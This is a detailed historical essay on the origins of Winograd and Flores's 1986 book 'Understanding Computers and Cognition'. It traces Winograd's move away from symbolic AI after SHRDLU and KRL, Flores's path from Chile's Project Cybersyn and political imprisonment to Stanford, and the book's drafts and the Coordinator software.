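# How Winograd and Flores came to write "Understanding Computers and Cognition"

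## Who were Winograd and Flores, and how did they come to work together?

*Understanding Computers and Cognition: A New Foundation for Design* is a book about what computers can and cannot do and how people should design them. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote it with Fernando Flores, a Chilean engineer who had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government. They claim in it that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior." The book took them about ten years. Ablex, a New Jersey publisher, published it in 1986, and Winograd lists a paperback the following year and translations into Italian, Spanish, German, French and Japanese in his *Curriculum Vitae*.

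Philosophers had attacked artificial intelligence before Winograd and Flores did, but Winograd had built the field's showpiece. As a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he wrote SHRDLU, a program that could hold a typed conversation in English about a set of toy blocks. Don Norman, who was on the board of the journal *Cognitive Psychology* in those years, recalled that the board thought Winograd's thesis so important that the journal gave it an entire issue. He was speaking in *Dialogue on Pluriversal Design* (2020), a panel discussion with Winograd and Flores from Northwestern's Center for HCI + Design. Norman then summed up the 1986 book, in what he admitted was a simplified view, as a declaration that the thesis was "all wrong".

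John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, had noticed Winograd's doubts about AI by January 1983. That month he added bracketed comments to an English translation of *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot* (1983), Le Monde's interview with Winograd. One reads, "Well it seems Terry doesn't believe in AI at all."

Flores was an unlikely author for a different reason: he had no training in computer science. At the 2020 panel, he recalled that Stanford had made him a research associate in the field when he knew nothing about it.

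### Winograd before 1976

Winograd first practised and later rejected symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and the rules a program uses to manipulate them. One symbol might stand for a red block, another for a table, and a third for the fact that the block rests on the table. A structure inside a program or a mind that stands for something in the world is called a representation. When someone asks such a program where the block is, it applies its rules to the symbols and prints the result without looking at anything.

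In the early 1970s three American universities led artificial intelligence research, and Winograd has described their approaches as quite different. At Carnegie Mellon, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to explain human thought. McCarthy, at Stanford, was a mathematician who regarded intelligence as a kind of logic. Hackers dominated at MIT. Winograd told Vendelø (2002), in *An interview with Terry A. Winograd*, that people there wanted to "build stuff and see what it did" and respected virtuoso programmers more than theorists.

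Winograd had studied linguistics before he came to MIT. At Colorado College, where he majored in mathematics, he persuaded an anthropology teacher to give him a readings course in the subject. He also learned to program there, on a desk-sized machine that a local hospital used for radiation therapy calculations. He then spent a year in London studying with the linguist Michael Halliday, whose theories started from the social uses of language. At MIT he found that the computer people and the linguists were barely on speaking terms. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI side, wanted his students to show that they could do better linguistics than Noam Chomsky's students. At parties, Chomsky's students walked away when Winograd told them where he worked.

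As Winograd remembered it in 2000, he was never a true believer in artificial intelligence the way Minsky was. He told Vendelø that he had no "philosophical commitment to artificial intelligence" and had wanted to understand how language works, using the computer as his tool. He had already left the field by then, so he had some reason to remember himself this way. But his account fits the order of events, since he took up linguistics before he joined an AI laboratory.

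After his doctorate in 1970, Winograd taught at MIT for three years. In 1973 he moved to Stanford, at first as a one-year replacement for a professor on leave, who never returned. He became an assistant professor the next year. AI researchers at Stanford were also divided into factions. McCarthy's group worked in a building in the hills, while Edward Feigenbaum's group worked on campus on programs for practical and commercial use. Winograd recalled that "you really didn't cross those boundaries".

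Winograd found more to interest him at the nearby Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where he was a consultant from 1972 to 1983, than in his own department at Stanford. Lawrence Fisher, a journalist who profiled both men, quotes him in strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017) as saying that Stanford "wasn't really an intellectual center for what I was doing". At PARC he worked on a language for representing knowledge inside programs. By 1976 his reputation was secure, but the project was going badly.

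### Flores, Allende and Cybersyn

Flores, three years older than Winograd, studied engineering at the Catholic University in Santiago and later took an administrative post there. His friend Bernardo Andrews, who had known him since they were seventeen, described this period in *Bernardo Andrews*, a 2022 interview from The Santiago Boys. Flores became fascinated by cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things, and set up study groups with colleagues and younger engineers. They read Norbert Wiener, who had helped found the subject, and Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied it to running companies.

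Chileans elected Allende president in 1970 on a programme of democratic socialism, and his government began to take over the country's main industries. It gave the job to the state development corporation, CORFO, which had no experience of running large firms. KoozArch's *how to manage a national economy the cybersyn operations room* gives Flores's title there as general technical manager, the third most senior post. In July 1971 Flores, then 28, wrote to Beer that he could now apply "scientific views on management and organization" to a whole country. The historian Eden Medina quotes the letter in *Project Cybersyn*. Beer arrived in Santiago that November.

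The system they planned, Project Cybersyn, had four parts. A network of telex machines (typewriters that send text over telephone lines) would carry production figures from the state's factories to a single mainframe computer every day. Statistical software would compare each new figure with earlier ones and classify any change as the start of a trend, a sudden step to a new level or a temporary blip. Officials could then focus on the industries in trouble without waiting for long monthly or yearly reports. The third part was a simulator for trying out economic policies, and the fourth was an operations room where managers would see the results and make decisions.

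Much of this was still unfinished when the government fell, but the telex network had proved useful in a way nobody had planned. In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike that threatened to stop the distribution of food and fuel. The government used the telex machines to find out which roads were open, keep track of its own trucks and send supplies where people needed them most. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Andrews remembered Flores as the head of operations during the strike.

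Flores came out of it with less faith in the technology. As Medina tells it, he still thought Cybersyn useful, but he now saw that it could do nothing about inflation, black markets, the loss of foreign credit or the threat of a coup. By early 1973 he had stepped back from the project. He became finance minister at the end of December 1972 and general secretary of the government in August 1973. (Fisher, in strategy+business' *Fernando Flores wants to make you an offer*, from 2009, puts the finance ministry in 1970. That cannot be right, since Flores wrote to Beer from the development corporation in July 1971.)

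Some of Flores's later thinking may go back to these years. Andrews recalled talking with him about how to run a conglomerate of state companies. They agreed that they needed to understand what people actually do at work, and soon found that they could not easily classify it. Years later Flores rang him from California to say that he had found the answer to an old conversation of theirs about communication. Andrews was a friend who went on to work for Flores, and he was speaking half a century later, so his account may be tidier than the events were. But Flores himself told Fisher something similar about his first contact with Californian computer research. He thought the researchers were wrong about computers, because "networks would be about communication, not just data". He did not tie the remark to Chile, though it describes rather well what had happened to the telex network during the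 strike.

### From a prison camp to the computer science department

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew Allende. Soldiers arrested Flores, and the new regime held him for three years, without charge by his own account. It sent him first to Dawson Island in the far south, along with other senior figures of the old government, and later to a camp at Ritoque on the Pacific coast. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Status of Human Rights in Chile* names Fernando Flores among the men in Barracks C at Ritoque when the commission's members visited on 27 July 1974.

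Flores's reading was the part of these years that mattered for the later book. The Commission noted that staff at the nearby air base checked everything that came in for the prisoners. Andrews recalled that he and others knowingly took a risk by sending books to Flores at Ritoque. Fisher wrote in 2009 that Flores's wife and friends smuggled books to him, and in 2017 that the biologist Humberto Maturana was one of the smugglers.

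Fisher's earlier profile also gives the fullest list of what Flores read. It includes Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher central to phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as it is lived. It also includes Maturana and his younger colleague Francisco Varela, Chilean biologists who denied that knowing consists of making an inner picture of an outside world, and John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who had developed J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts. A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as promising or requesting. Winograd gave *Le Monde* the example of "I will come tomorrow." Whoever says this has made a promise, which changes the situation.

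All three strands appear in the book, so the list may have been shaped by hindsight. Fisher gives no source for it, and he was writing more than thirty years later, when the book's contents were well known. Flores probably did read philosophy in prison, but the exact titles are less certain.

The San Francisco chapter of Amnesty International, which campaigns for political prisoners, adopted Flores as a "prisoner of conscience" and negotiated his release in 1976. Winograd and Fisher both say that his release depended on a job, and that the job was a research position in Stanford's computer science department. According to Winograd, the Chilean government insisted that Flores have a job waiting for him outside the country. Fisher adds that the position was for one year.

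Accounts differ on who arranged Flores's position at Stanford. Winograd told Vendelø that two professors in the department, Robert Floyd and George Dantzig, created it. They could draw on several grants for work close enough to what Flores had done before he entered government to justify hiring him, and they asked for nothing specific in return. Winograd did not say what that work was. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, seems the most likely link, since Dantzig was one of its founders and Andrews remembered Flores taking a keen interest in it. Fisher wrote in 2009 that "an Amnesty member with ties to Stanford" helped to create the position. In 2017 he wrote that one of Flores's rescuers "had a position there", which could mean that the rescuer worked in the department or had a job to offer.

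These versions may all describe the same event. Floyd or Dantzig could have belonged to Amnesty, or somebody from Amnesty could have approached them. Winograd's version deserves the most weight because it is the only one with names and he was a member of the department at the time. But he must have learned the story second-hand, because he didn't know Flores was there when Flores first arrived.

### The first meeting

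The fullest description of how the two men met comes from the February 2000 interview with Vendelø. At a meeting, Winograd was introduced to Varela, who asked him how Fernando Flores was. Winograd had never heard of him. Varela told him that Flores was at Stanford, and Winograd answered that Stanford was a big place. When Varela added that Flores was in the computer science department, Winograd said this could not be, since he belonged to that department and went to all the faculty meetings. Back in California, he looked Flores up and found that Varela was right.

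The story sounds as if it has been improved in retelling, but it is plausible. Flores had just spent three years in prison and was adjusting to a new country, and Winograd recalled that Flores spent little time in the department. The post existed to get him out of Chile, so nobody had much reason to expect him to be there regularly.

Flores wanted to know who in the department might be interested in talking to him, and he and Winograd began to meet casually. Then Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science and told him to read it. Winograd did, and their discussions of it eventually led to a joint paper. Winograd did not name the book. He called Flores probably the most intellectual person he had ever known, someone who could "read six philosophy books before breakfast".

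Flores told his side at the 2020 panel, and it survives in an automatic transcript that is partly gibberish. The readable parts support Winograd's account. Flores mentions three years in prison, the research post, a wonderful person he found at Stanford, and a friend they had in common. The transcript gives the friend's name as "sensical Layla", but Flores almost certainly meant Francisco Varela, whose name the software also garbled elsewhere in the discussion. He also recalled that they soon wanted to write a paper together. In the readable parts, he does not mention the book on the philosophy of science or the exchange between Varela and Winograd, which he had not witnessed.

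Fisher leaves Varela out of both versions of the meeting. In 2009 he wrote only that Winograd and Flores became friends soon after Flores reached Stanford, and that Winograd introduced Flores to Searle and to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose informal lunches at Berkeley Winograd and Flores later attended. In 2017 he dated the meeting to 1976. Winograd gave Vendelø no date, but he described Flores as newly flown in from prison, which suggests the same year or shortly after. Fisher had interviewed both men, so where his account agrees with theirs, he is mostly repeating what they told him.

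Flores did not stay at Stanford long. He had gone into politics before finishing a doctorate and still wanted one, so he enrolled at Berkeley, where Winograd officially sat on his committee. "It was never a question who was leading and who was following", Winograd told Vendelø.

In January 1983, three years before the book appeared, Winograd told *Le Monde* what he had learned from Flores. The interviewer asked why he had chosen to write a book with a philosopher and former minister rather than another scientist. Winograd replied that "our collaboration came first, and the book followed." He said that Flores had lived in politics and knew how closely language is bound up with action. Winograd, with his background in mathematics and computing, had thought of language more as a formal system, but he changed his mind under Flores's influence.

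## Why did Winograd turn away from symbolic language programs?

Winograd already had doubts about symbolic language programs when he met Flores, though he told Le Monde in 1983 that Flores had changed his mind about language. In 1973 he had published an account of SHRDLU that ended with the program's basic limitations. His next large project, at Xerox PARC, was going badly by the time he and Flores began to talk.

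### How SHRDLU worked

Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed sentences in English and the program typed replies. A screen showed a table with coloured blocks, some pyramids and a box, and a simulated robot hand that moved them. Winograd told Vendelø that Minsky had first suggested children's stories as a subject, because he thought them much simpler than stories for adults. Winograd doubted this. Other people at the laboratory were building robot arms that moved real blocks, so he and Minsky settled on a program that could hold a conversation about moving blocks.

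Winograd wanted his program to use several kinds of knowledge at once, because people do. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973) gives the example of Sam and Bill, who wanted to take the girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". Grammar doesn't determine who "they" are, but a reader works it out from knowing that the person who invites usually pays.

SHRDLU therefore had a parser, which worked out the grammar of a sentence, and a dictionary in which each definition was a small program. Another part of the system answered questions and made plans by reasoning from a list of simple facts about the table. Each object had a name such as B1, and the list recorded that B1 was a block, that it was red, where it stood and what it supported.

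The first command in Winograd's published dialogue is "pick up a big red block". SHRDLU dealt with it roughly like this:

1. The parser found a command with a verb, "pick up", and a group of words describing an object, "a big red block".
2. The dictionary programs turned these words into instructions. "A" meant that any suitable object would do. "Pick up", applied to a single object, meant grasping it and raising the hand. (Applied to several toys, it would have meant putting them away in the box.)
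3. The reasoning part searched the list for something that was a block, was red and was big. If a candidate failed one of these tests, the program went back and tried another.
4. The block it chose had a green one on top. The procedure for clearing an object was to check whether anything rested on it, get rid of whatever did, and check again. Getting rid of the green block meant putting it down somewhere else, so the program had to find an empty space and work out where to move the hand.
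5. With the top clear, the hand on the screen lifted the red block, and the program typed "OK".

The program took ten or fifteen seconds on average to reply. It kept a record of which goal had led to which, so it could answer questions about what it had done. Later in the dialogue, the user asks why it cleared off a cube, and then keeps asking why. Each answer comes from one goal higher in the record, until there are no goals left and the program replies that it acted because the user asked it to.

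In practice the steps overlapped, and Winograd considered this the most important feature of the design. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two possible meanings. The parser first treated "the blue pyramid on the block" as one object. Because "the" implies a particular object, the program immediately searched its list of facts for such a pyramid. There was none, so the parser went back, treated "the blue pyramid" as the object, and treated the rest as the place to put it.

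SHRDLU worked because its list of objects and positions was complete. If the list contained no pyramid on a block, no such pyramid existed. When the user remarked that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program could flatly answer that there had been only four. Nobody has a list like that for a kitchen, let alone a city, so a person who can't find something another person mentions has to wonder whether they misheard or whether it is in another room.

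### From blocks to ordinary language

Winograd chose the tiny world on purpose. In 1973 he wrote that it was "clearly folly at this point" to try to give a program everything a person brings to a conversation. He wanted to give his program deep knowledge of a very small subject, and to learn from that how the different kinds of knowledge fit together.

He also warned readers not to trust what a program seems to be able to do. ELIZA and STUDENT, two well-known programs of the 1960s, performed impressively, he wrote, because their authors had severely restricted the kind of understanding they attempted. Critics soon made a similar complaint about SHRDLU. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told strategy+business that SHRDLU had "the illusion of broader capabilities" but could handle only a few words and concepts. Winograd now calls this objection "a perfectly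 legitimate critique".

Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert called domains like the table of blocks in Winograd's program "micro worlds", and believed that a computer with enough memory and processing power could understand a great many of them. The disagreement was therefore over whether ordinary understanding consists of many micro worlds added together.

One of Winograd's own examples from 1973 suggests that a micro world is too limited for understanding ordinary language. Someone drops a bottle of Coke on the table "and it broke". Most people would guess that the bottle broke. If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, it was probably the table, since nobody mends a Coke bottle with tools. If the speaker has asked for the furniture polish, it was the bottle, because polishing a broken table would be pointless. To follow this, a listener needs to know about bottles, tables, repairs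 and polish, and also to guess what the speaker wants. No micro world contains all of that. Winograd admitted that SHRDLU made only the most primitive use of such reasoning.

Winograd went further in the same passage, writing that one of SHRDLU's basic shortcomings was that it did not deal with all the implications of seeing language as communication between two intelligent people. He published this while Flores was still in Chile.

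Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had taught at MIT before he moved to Berkeley, thought that adding more facts would never solve the problem. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people understand things against a background of skills, habits and bodily experience that they have never put into words. A programmer could try to write this background down as facts, but the program would then need rules to decide which facts matter in the present situation, further rules to recognise the situation, and so on without end. People avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, so they do not have to work it out from nothing. Even a simple story leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. Programs repeatedly failed to understand the children's stories that Minsky had thought so simple, and these failures became evidence for Dreyfus's argument.

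strategy+business quotes Dreyfus as writing that the programs "lacked the common sense of a four-year-old", and dates the remark to 1972. It must be later. The same passage uses the label "GOFAI", for "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", which the philosopher John Haugeland coined in the 1980s. For Dreyfus's argument against micro worlds, Winograd (1993), in *Heidegger et la conception des systèmes informatiques*, sends readers to the preface of the second edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, which came out in 1979. By then the two men probably knew each other.

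Dreyfus's regress is a strong argument against writing out common sense by hand, but a weaker one against machines in general. Today's language models easily handle sentences like the one about the Coke bottle, and they learned to do so from enormous amounts of text, without anyone listing the facts for them. But in the abstract of a recent HCI Seminar talk, *What's up with AI?*, Winograd writes that such models have "no real understanding or intention", though they can still be useful.

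### The trouble with KRL

When Winograd saw SHRDLU's limits, he tried to find better ways of using symbols. In a survey lecture in 1973 he placed SHRDLU in only the first generation of language programs, and he soon stopped working on it. At PARC he and Daniel Bobrow, who had also worked on language at MIT, designed KRL (knowledge representation language). They meant it as a tool for writing programs that could understand language about much larger subjects than blocks.

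KRL organised a program's knowledge around things and events. A description could be incomplete, and the same event could be described in several ways, for example as a journey and as a visit. A program would recognise something new by comparing it with a stored description of a typical case.

Bobrow and Winograd (1977) reported on the first version in *Experience with KRL-0*. They wrote more about their difficulties and disappointments than about their successes, because they had learned more from the problems. *The underlying structures of KRL-1* (1979), an internal design note from Xerox PARC, describes one of these problems. KRL-0 offered programmers many ways to describe things, with only an intuitive guide to when to use each. Its designers then had to consider every possible combination of these forms. For some they specified exactly what the system would do, and for others they left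 the decision to the user. In the second version, KRL-1, they tried to give each form a precise meaning.

In the 1991 *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, Winograd said that KRL had attempted too much. He and Bobrow wanted it to be pleasant for engineers to read and write, to work like human memory, and to have as firm a foundation as logic. It "just bogged down under the weight" of these aims, he said. strategy+business adds that the computers of the time were too weak for the work.

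These are all engineering problems. A researcher facing them could reasonably conclude that the next version needed fewer aims and a faster machine, and people at PARC were still working on KRL-1 in June 1979. KRL's troubles can explain why Winograd was discouraged, but not why he came to think the whole approach was mistaken.

### Lunches at Berkeley

As a student, Winograd had worked among people who regarded Dreyfus as an enemy. Papert, who supervised his thesis, had written a long attack called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which he said was meant to show that Dreyfus's errors were "not occasional". In a 1989 talk on Heidegger and computing, Winograd recalled that for twenty years the atmosphere at the MIT laboratory was openly hostile to any discussion of the implications of Dreyfus's criticism.

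After Flores arrived in California, he and Winograd began going to the informal lunches that Dreyfus and Searle led at Berkeley. Searle, like Dreyfus, became unpopular with AI researchers. In 1980 he published his Chinese room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives sensible answers he doesn't understand. According to strategy+business, the talk at the lunches ranged widely and nobody tried to convert anybody. Winograd came away thinking of cognition as fundamentally biological. That sounds at least as much like Maturana, whom Flores had read, as like Dreyfus, and it is hard to say which ideas Winograd got from whom.

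Winograd has given Dreyfus a great deal of credit. In a foreword that Vendelø quotes, he wrote that their conversations influenced his "complete shift of research direction", away from AI and towards the way people interact with computers. In the 1989 talk he said that computer scientists knew Heidegger almost entirely through Dreyfus, whose writings had deeply influenced his own work. Winograd had reason to be generous on both occasions, since the foreword introduced a book of essays in Dreyfus's honour and the talk was at a Heidegger conference in Berkeley.

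Dreyfus explained why programs like SHRDLU would not grow into general understanding, while Flores, who had come to language from politics, gave Winograd another way to think about what language is for. In the *Le Monde* interview, Winograd concluded that if language is action, people should design workplace computers around that idea. He also said that a computer is not qualified to act on its word, because it is not a member of society. McCarthy objected in a bracketed comment that a computer might still be "capable of doing what it said it would do."

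### The 1980 paper

Winograd made the change public in "What Does It Mean to Understand Language?", a 1980 article in *Cognitive Science*. He first tried to write it as a structured argument but found that unconvincing, so he described how his own views had developed instead.

In the article he distinguished four domains in which people can study language. The first is the structure of sentences, which linguists usually study. The second is the correspondence between sentences and the world, which covers what words refer to and whether statements are true. The third is the mental processes by which people produce or understand sentences. The fourth is human action and interaction, where an utterance is an act with consequences for the people involved. A request, for instance, leads to other actions and to commitments about the future.

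SHRDLU and KRL had dealt with structure, correspondence and mental processes. Winograd now wanted researchers to pay far more attention to action and interaction. He drew on speech act theory, Maturana's work, and hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, according to which a reader or listener always starts from a background of prior assumptions.

The article kept part of Winograd's earlier view of language. In 1973 he had written that people could think of all language use as "activating procedures within the hearer". So he already saw speaking as a way of making something happen, but he thought it happened inside the hearer's head, much as it does inside a computer. He also believed that the basic ideas of programming were central to all cognitive processes. By 1980 he was looking at what happens between people. If someone promises to come tomorrow, for example, a program can store the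 sentence, but the obligation is between the speaker and the hearer.

### Out of AI

Winograd continued technical work after he changed his mind. In the same year, 1980, he published a paper on computer reasoning in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He was also writing a textbook, *Language as a Cognitive Process*. His CV lists the first volume, the 650-page *Syntax*, under 1983. He had planned a series, but according to IT History Society's *Terry Allen Winograd*, no other volume appeared. The page quotes him as saying he had come to see that people understand each other only because listeners are intelligent. Since a computer is not, he thought, other ways of interacting with it can work better than conversation. Syntax is the part of language that rules describe best. Later volumes would have had to deal with meaning, and he no longer believed in the kind of account he had set out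 to give.

Stanford HAI's *Generative Frictions* (2025), the announcement of a public conversation with Winograd, dates his disillusionment to the late 1970s and attributes it to AI's narrow focus on symbol manipulation. The documents of the time fit this account, but a single cause is difficult to name. The technical trouble came first, since he had described SHRDLU's limits by 1973. For several years he responded as an engineer would, by designing a better language for representing knowledge, KRL. He began to treat the failures as evidence against the approach itself only after he started talking with Flores and Dreyfus. Without KRL's difficulties, he might have found it easier to ignore their philosophy, as most of his colleagues did.

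A less charitable explanation was also circulating at Stanford. In the same computer file as McCarthy's comments on the *Le Monde* interview, someone who signed as HPM wrote that if Winograd had been thinking this way since his thesis, it was "no wonder so little has come of his work since". On this view, the philosophy had caused the lack of results. That fits the dates poorly, because KRL-0 was in difficulty by 1977, when Winograd had known Flores for about a year at most.

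In his essay *Thinking machines* (1991), Winograd traced AI's difficulties to a basic philosophy rather than to the details of circuits or Boolean logic. He told Vendelø that he believed thinking to be "purely a mechanical process", but he rejected the idea that a person thinking about a dog activates something like a computer's symbol for a dog.

Winograd said that politics was not the reason either. In the early 1980s he helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed the use of computers in nuclear weapons systems. When Vendelø asked whether this was connected with his leaving AI, he answered that "the two issues are really separate". The group was trying to prevent a nuclear war and took no position on whether the theory of AI was right. But he also told Vendelø that he and Minsky had different values. He thought Minsky pursued higher intelligence as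 a good in itself, while he had always been more political and put other human values first. This difference may have made it easier for him to leave the field.

After leaving AI, Winograd told Vendelø, he "had no label" for his work for about five years. He was writing a sort of philosophy without being a philosopher, and his work with Flores gave graduate students in computer science nothing concrete to do. He eventually settled on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Looking back, he thought he had always been doing it. He had written language programs partly to understand human language and partly to make computers easier to use, and he came to see that a computer can be easy to use without understanding English. In *Interview with Terry Winograd* he still describes interaction design as a kind of dialogue, by which he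 means the sequence and flow of what a person does with the machine.

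## How did their conversations become a book?

Flores and Winograd (1986) recall in the preface to *Understanding Computers and Cognition* that when they started talking, they "had no idea where our discussions would lead". The dialogue became a paper and then a book, which went through a series of drafts "whose focus shifted dramatically". Winograd remembered nearly the same sequence when he spoke to Vendelø in 2000, but with a monograph between the paper and the book.

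Winograd and Flores don't explain in the preface what the focus was at first, or when it changed. The title of an early draft gives some idea of the original focus.

### A draft from 1978

By 19 March 1978, about two years after Flores reached California, they had written a 24-page paper draft, *How can we understand cognition?*, which is now in Stanford's archives. The library's catalogue lists Flores as the draft's creator and Winograd as a contributor.

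The draft is in a folder of course material and readings for a seminar in computational linguistics that Winograd taught that winter, so he was probably showing these ideas to students while work on KRL was still going on at Xerox PARC. The folder also contains a 17-page book chapter, which the catalogue lists as *The Foundations of Knowledge in Everyday Life* and dates to 1978. That is probably the date of the course, because the opening part of *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), by the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, has the same title. They argued that people build up the reality they take for granted through their everyday dealings with one another, which was an unusual subject for this seminar.

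The folder is in Edward Feigenbaum's papers, so the draft evidently passed from one of Stanford's two AI factions to the other, though Feigenbaum may not have read it.

This is probably the paper that later grew into the book. It is the right length, has both men's names on it, and is early enough. Its title is a question about cognition and doesn't mention computers or design, which are both in the book's title. In 1978 the two men seem to have thought of their subject as how people know things, and of computers as one case of it. The title is weak evidence for this, since a paper for a computational linguistics seminar presumably said something about computers.

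The order of the names is also different, with Winograd's first on the book's cover. Himanka writes in *Ohjelmoinnin fenomenologisista lähtökohdista*, a Finnish article on the book's roots in phenomenology, that Winograd later thought Flores had led the writing. Himanka's source is the interview with Vendelø, but Winograd's remark there about who was leading concerned Flores's doctoral committee. The catalogue entry is somewhat better evidence that Flores led at the start, although a librarian may have just copied the names in the order they appeared on the first page.

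Winograd published part of the argument under his name alone in a 1980 article in *Cognitive Science*, six years before the book.

### The office of the future

By then Flores was working towards a doctorate at Berkeley. According to Fisher's 2009 profile in strategy+business, Dreyfus used his influence to get him into the graduate programme in interdisciplinary studies. Riegler, in *Konstruierte Illusionen*, a German essay on the book, names Flores's supervisors as Dreyfus, Dreyfus's brother Stuart, Searle and Ann Markusen. Flores also saw what computer researchers were building when Winograd took him to PARC and to SRI International, another research institute nearby. Engineers at PARC were developing some of the first local computer networks.

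Flores finished his dissertation, *Management and Communication in the Office of the Future*, in 1982. In it, he expected many people to communicate through computer networks and software to help teams coordinate their work. According to Fisher, 3Com built the first adaptor for linking personal computers over Ethernet a year later. Riegler describes the dissertation as already containing a method for coaching people and organising the flow of work, influenced by Heidegger and Maturana. So Flores was applying their ideas, which Winograd also drew on, to office work four years before he and Winograd published their book.

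### How the project looked to AI researchers in 1983

When Winograd gave an interview to Le Monde in January 1983, the interviewer already had a title for the book, which the English translation gives as "Understanding the Computer and Cognition". Winograd said that his long conversations with Flores had dealt with subjects like the ones "later developed in the book", which suggests that much of it already existed.

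He also said that the two of them were studying the actions people perform through language, which are only some of the things people do. He could create a promise with words, or even a whole new social organisation, but he "could never eat my sandwich with a sentence". When the interviewer asked whether computers would take over decisions, Winograd answered that this was a political and economic problem. Someone who let a computer do all the work would still be responsible for the decisions, because they had programmed it.

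McCarthy wrote his bracketed comments on the translation between 26 and 28 January. He had taken the text from a file on an MIT computer, so people there may have been reading it too. Beside the question about the book he wrote, "Oh, what fun there will be in taking this book apart!" He added that the book would be very fashionable.

Much of what McCarthy wrote was mockery. He asked of the passage about the sandwich, "What are they talking about?" He responded more usefully to Winograd's remark about responsibility by asking about "the person who hired the programmer". Several colleagues added notes at the end of the file, and McCarthy asked them whether they now understood why inflation in Chile had reached 500 percent in 1973, when Flores was finance minister for part of the year.

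The one serious argument among the jokes was about Winograd's claim that a computer would never be able to handle every unforeseen situation, because it lacked the brain's "spontaneous, adaptive aptitude". McCarthy wrote that he fundamentally disagreed. He thought programmers do not have to foresee each situation in detail if they can describe situations generally enough for the program to respond to new ones. A colleague who signed as TGD added that people under stress often do precisely the wrong thing, and that "never" is a very long time. These were good objections to what Winograd had told the newspaper. Computers have since become much more adaptable, though mostly by learning from data rather than by the method McCarthy had in mind.

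But the researchers were all reacting to a newspaper interview that had been translated at least once, not to the text of the book. One of them, RJT, pointed this out. RJT thought the interview looked as if a computer had translated it, put part of the blame on the interviewer, and said that most people quoted in the press have had good cause to be outraged. The file is therefore better evidence of the mood among Stanford's AI researchers than of any considered case against Winograd and Flores.

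McCarthy does not seem to have softened after the book appeared. Reid Hoffman, who joined Stanford's symbolic systems programme in 1987 and later founded LinkedIn, told strategy+business that McCarthy had described Winograd to him as "totally crazy, gone off the deep end". Hoffman was recalling this some thirty years later, but it sounds consistent with McCarthy's written comments.

### Action Technologies and the Coordinator

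Three more years passed between the interview and publication, and both men were busy with other work. Winograd published his syntax textbook in 1983 and joined the national board of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in 1984, while Flores was building a company.

The company, Action Technologies, was meant to turn the idea in Flores's dissertation into software. Werner Erhard, who created the est self-improvement seminars, was an early investor and also used ideas about speech acts in his later courses. The company's main product, the Coordinator, came out in the mid-1980s. Fisher's 2017 profile gives the year as 1986, the same year as the book.

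The Coordinator was an email and calendar program that made people state what they were doing with their words. They had to label each message, for example as a "request" or an "offer", and each meeting as either a "conversation for action", meant to get something done, or a "conversation for possibilities". The software linked these messages and meetings across the network so that everyone involved could follow them. A manager who writes "we need the figures by Friday" in an ordinary email may be asking a colleague for them or just worrying aloud, but in the Coordinator she had to specify which she meant.

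Fisher says the program had a small but loyal following. Mitch Kapor, the founder of Lotus, called it "a real eye-opener", and Fisher counts Lotus Notes among the later products it influenced.

Winograd's role in the company at the beginning is less clear. Fisher wrote in a 2009 profile that the two men started it together, and in 2017 that Winograd took a year's leave to help Flores set it up. But Winograd does not list this leave in his CV, though he lists two later ones, and he dates his consulting for Action Technologies from 1987 to 1996. Fisher could still be right, since Winograd might have left a sabbatical or informal help to a friend off his CV.

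The Coordinator also appears in the book, as an example of software designed on Winograd and Flores's principles. Claire O'Malley (1988), a researcher at the Open University who reviewed the book in *Book Reviews*, found it a poor one. She pointed out that, by Winograd and Flores's own account, people notice the structure of a conversation only when something goes wrong. But a program that asks for a label on every message makes them attend to that structure all the time. She concluded that the Coordinator seemed open to the same criticisms that Winograd and Flores made of programs that try to converse in English. They warned that this kind of interaction would not suit every conversation, but in her view they failed to show that it suited the ones they had designed it for.

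This is a serious difficulty. People at work sometimes need to make a promise explicit, and a reminder can be useful. But in the book's own terms, that justifies offering the labels when they are needed, whereas the Coordinator required them.

### From cognition to design

The dates suggest, but don't prove, that office software turned a paper about cognition into a book about design. In 1978 Winograd and Flores were writing about how to understand cognition. Flores then wrote his dissertation and started a company, and in 1986 the book appeared with "design" in its subtitle. Its eleventh chapter is called "Management and conversation", which is very close to the title of the dissertation.

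Winograd and Flores give a different account in the preface. They write that they were first attracted to biology, hermeneutics and phenomenology because these offered a better understanding of "the larger human context" of cognition. They were then surprised to find the ideas so relevant to their practical work, which they describe as designing computer systems and managing complex organisations. The philosophy led them to reject assumptions they had long held about computers. This raised new questions, which led them to look more carefully at "what people actually do with computers".

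People write prefaces last, and this one may make the book's origins look simpler than they were. There are other reasons to doubt that the dissertation and the company fully explain the book. Winograd already wanted to make computers easier to use when he was writing language programs. His 1980 article dealt with requests and commitments two years before Flores finished his dissertation. Flores had been thinking about communication in organisations since his time in Allende's government, which he and Winograd mention in the preface along with the cybernetics project.

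The part of the book on design is also short, at two of the twelve chapters. Winograd later described the end of the book as "a kind of open promissory note", a statement that the theory should guide the design of systems. The book did contain a working example, a commercial product, but Winograd was explaining why he moved into human-computer interaction, and one product did not give his graduate students a research programme. In her earlier review, O'Malley similarly thought that Winograd and Flores offered ways of thinking about design but no theory for it.

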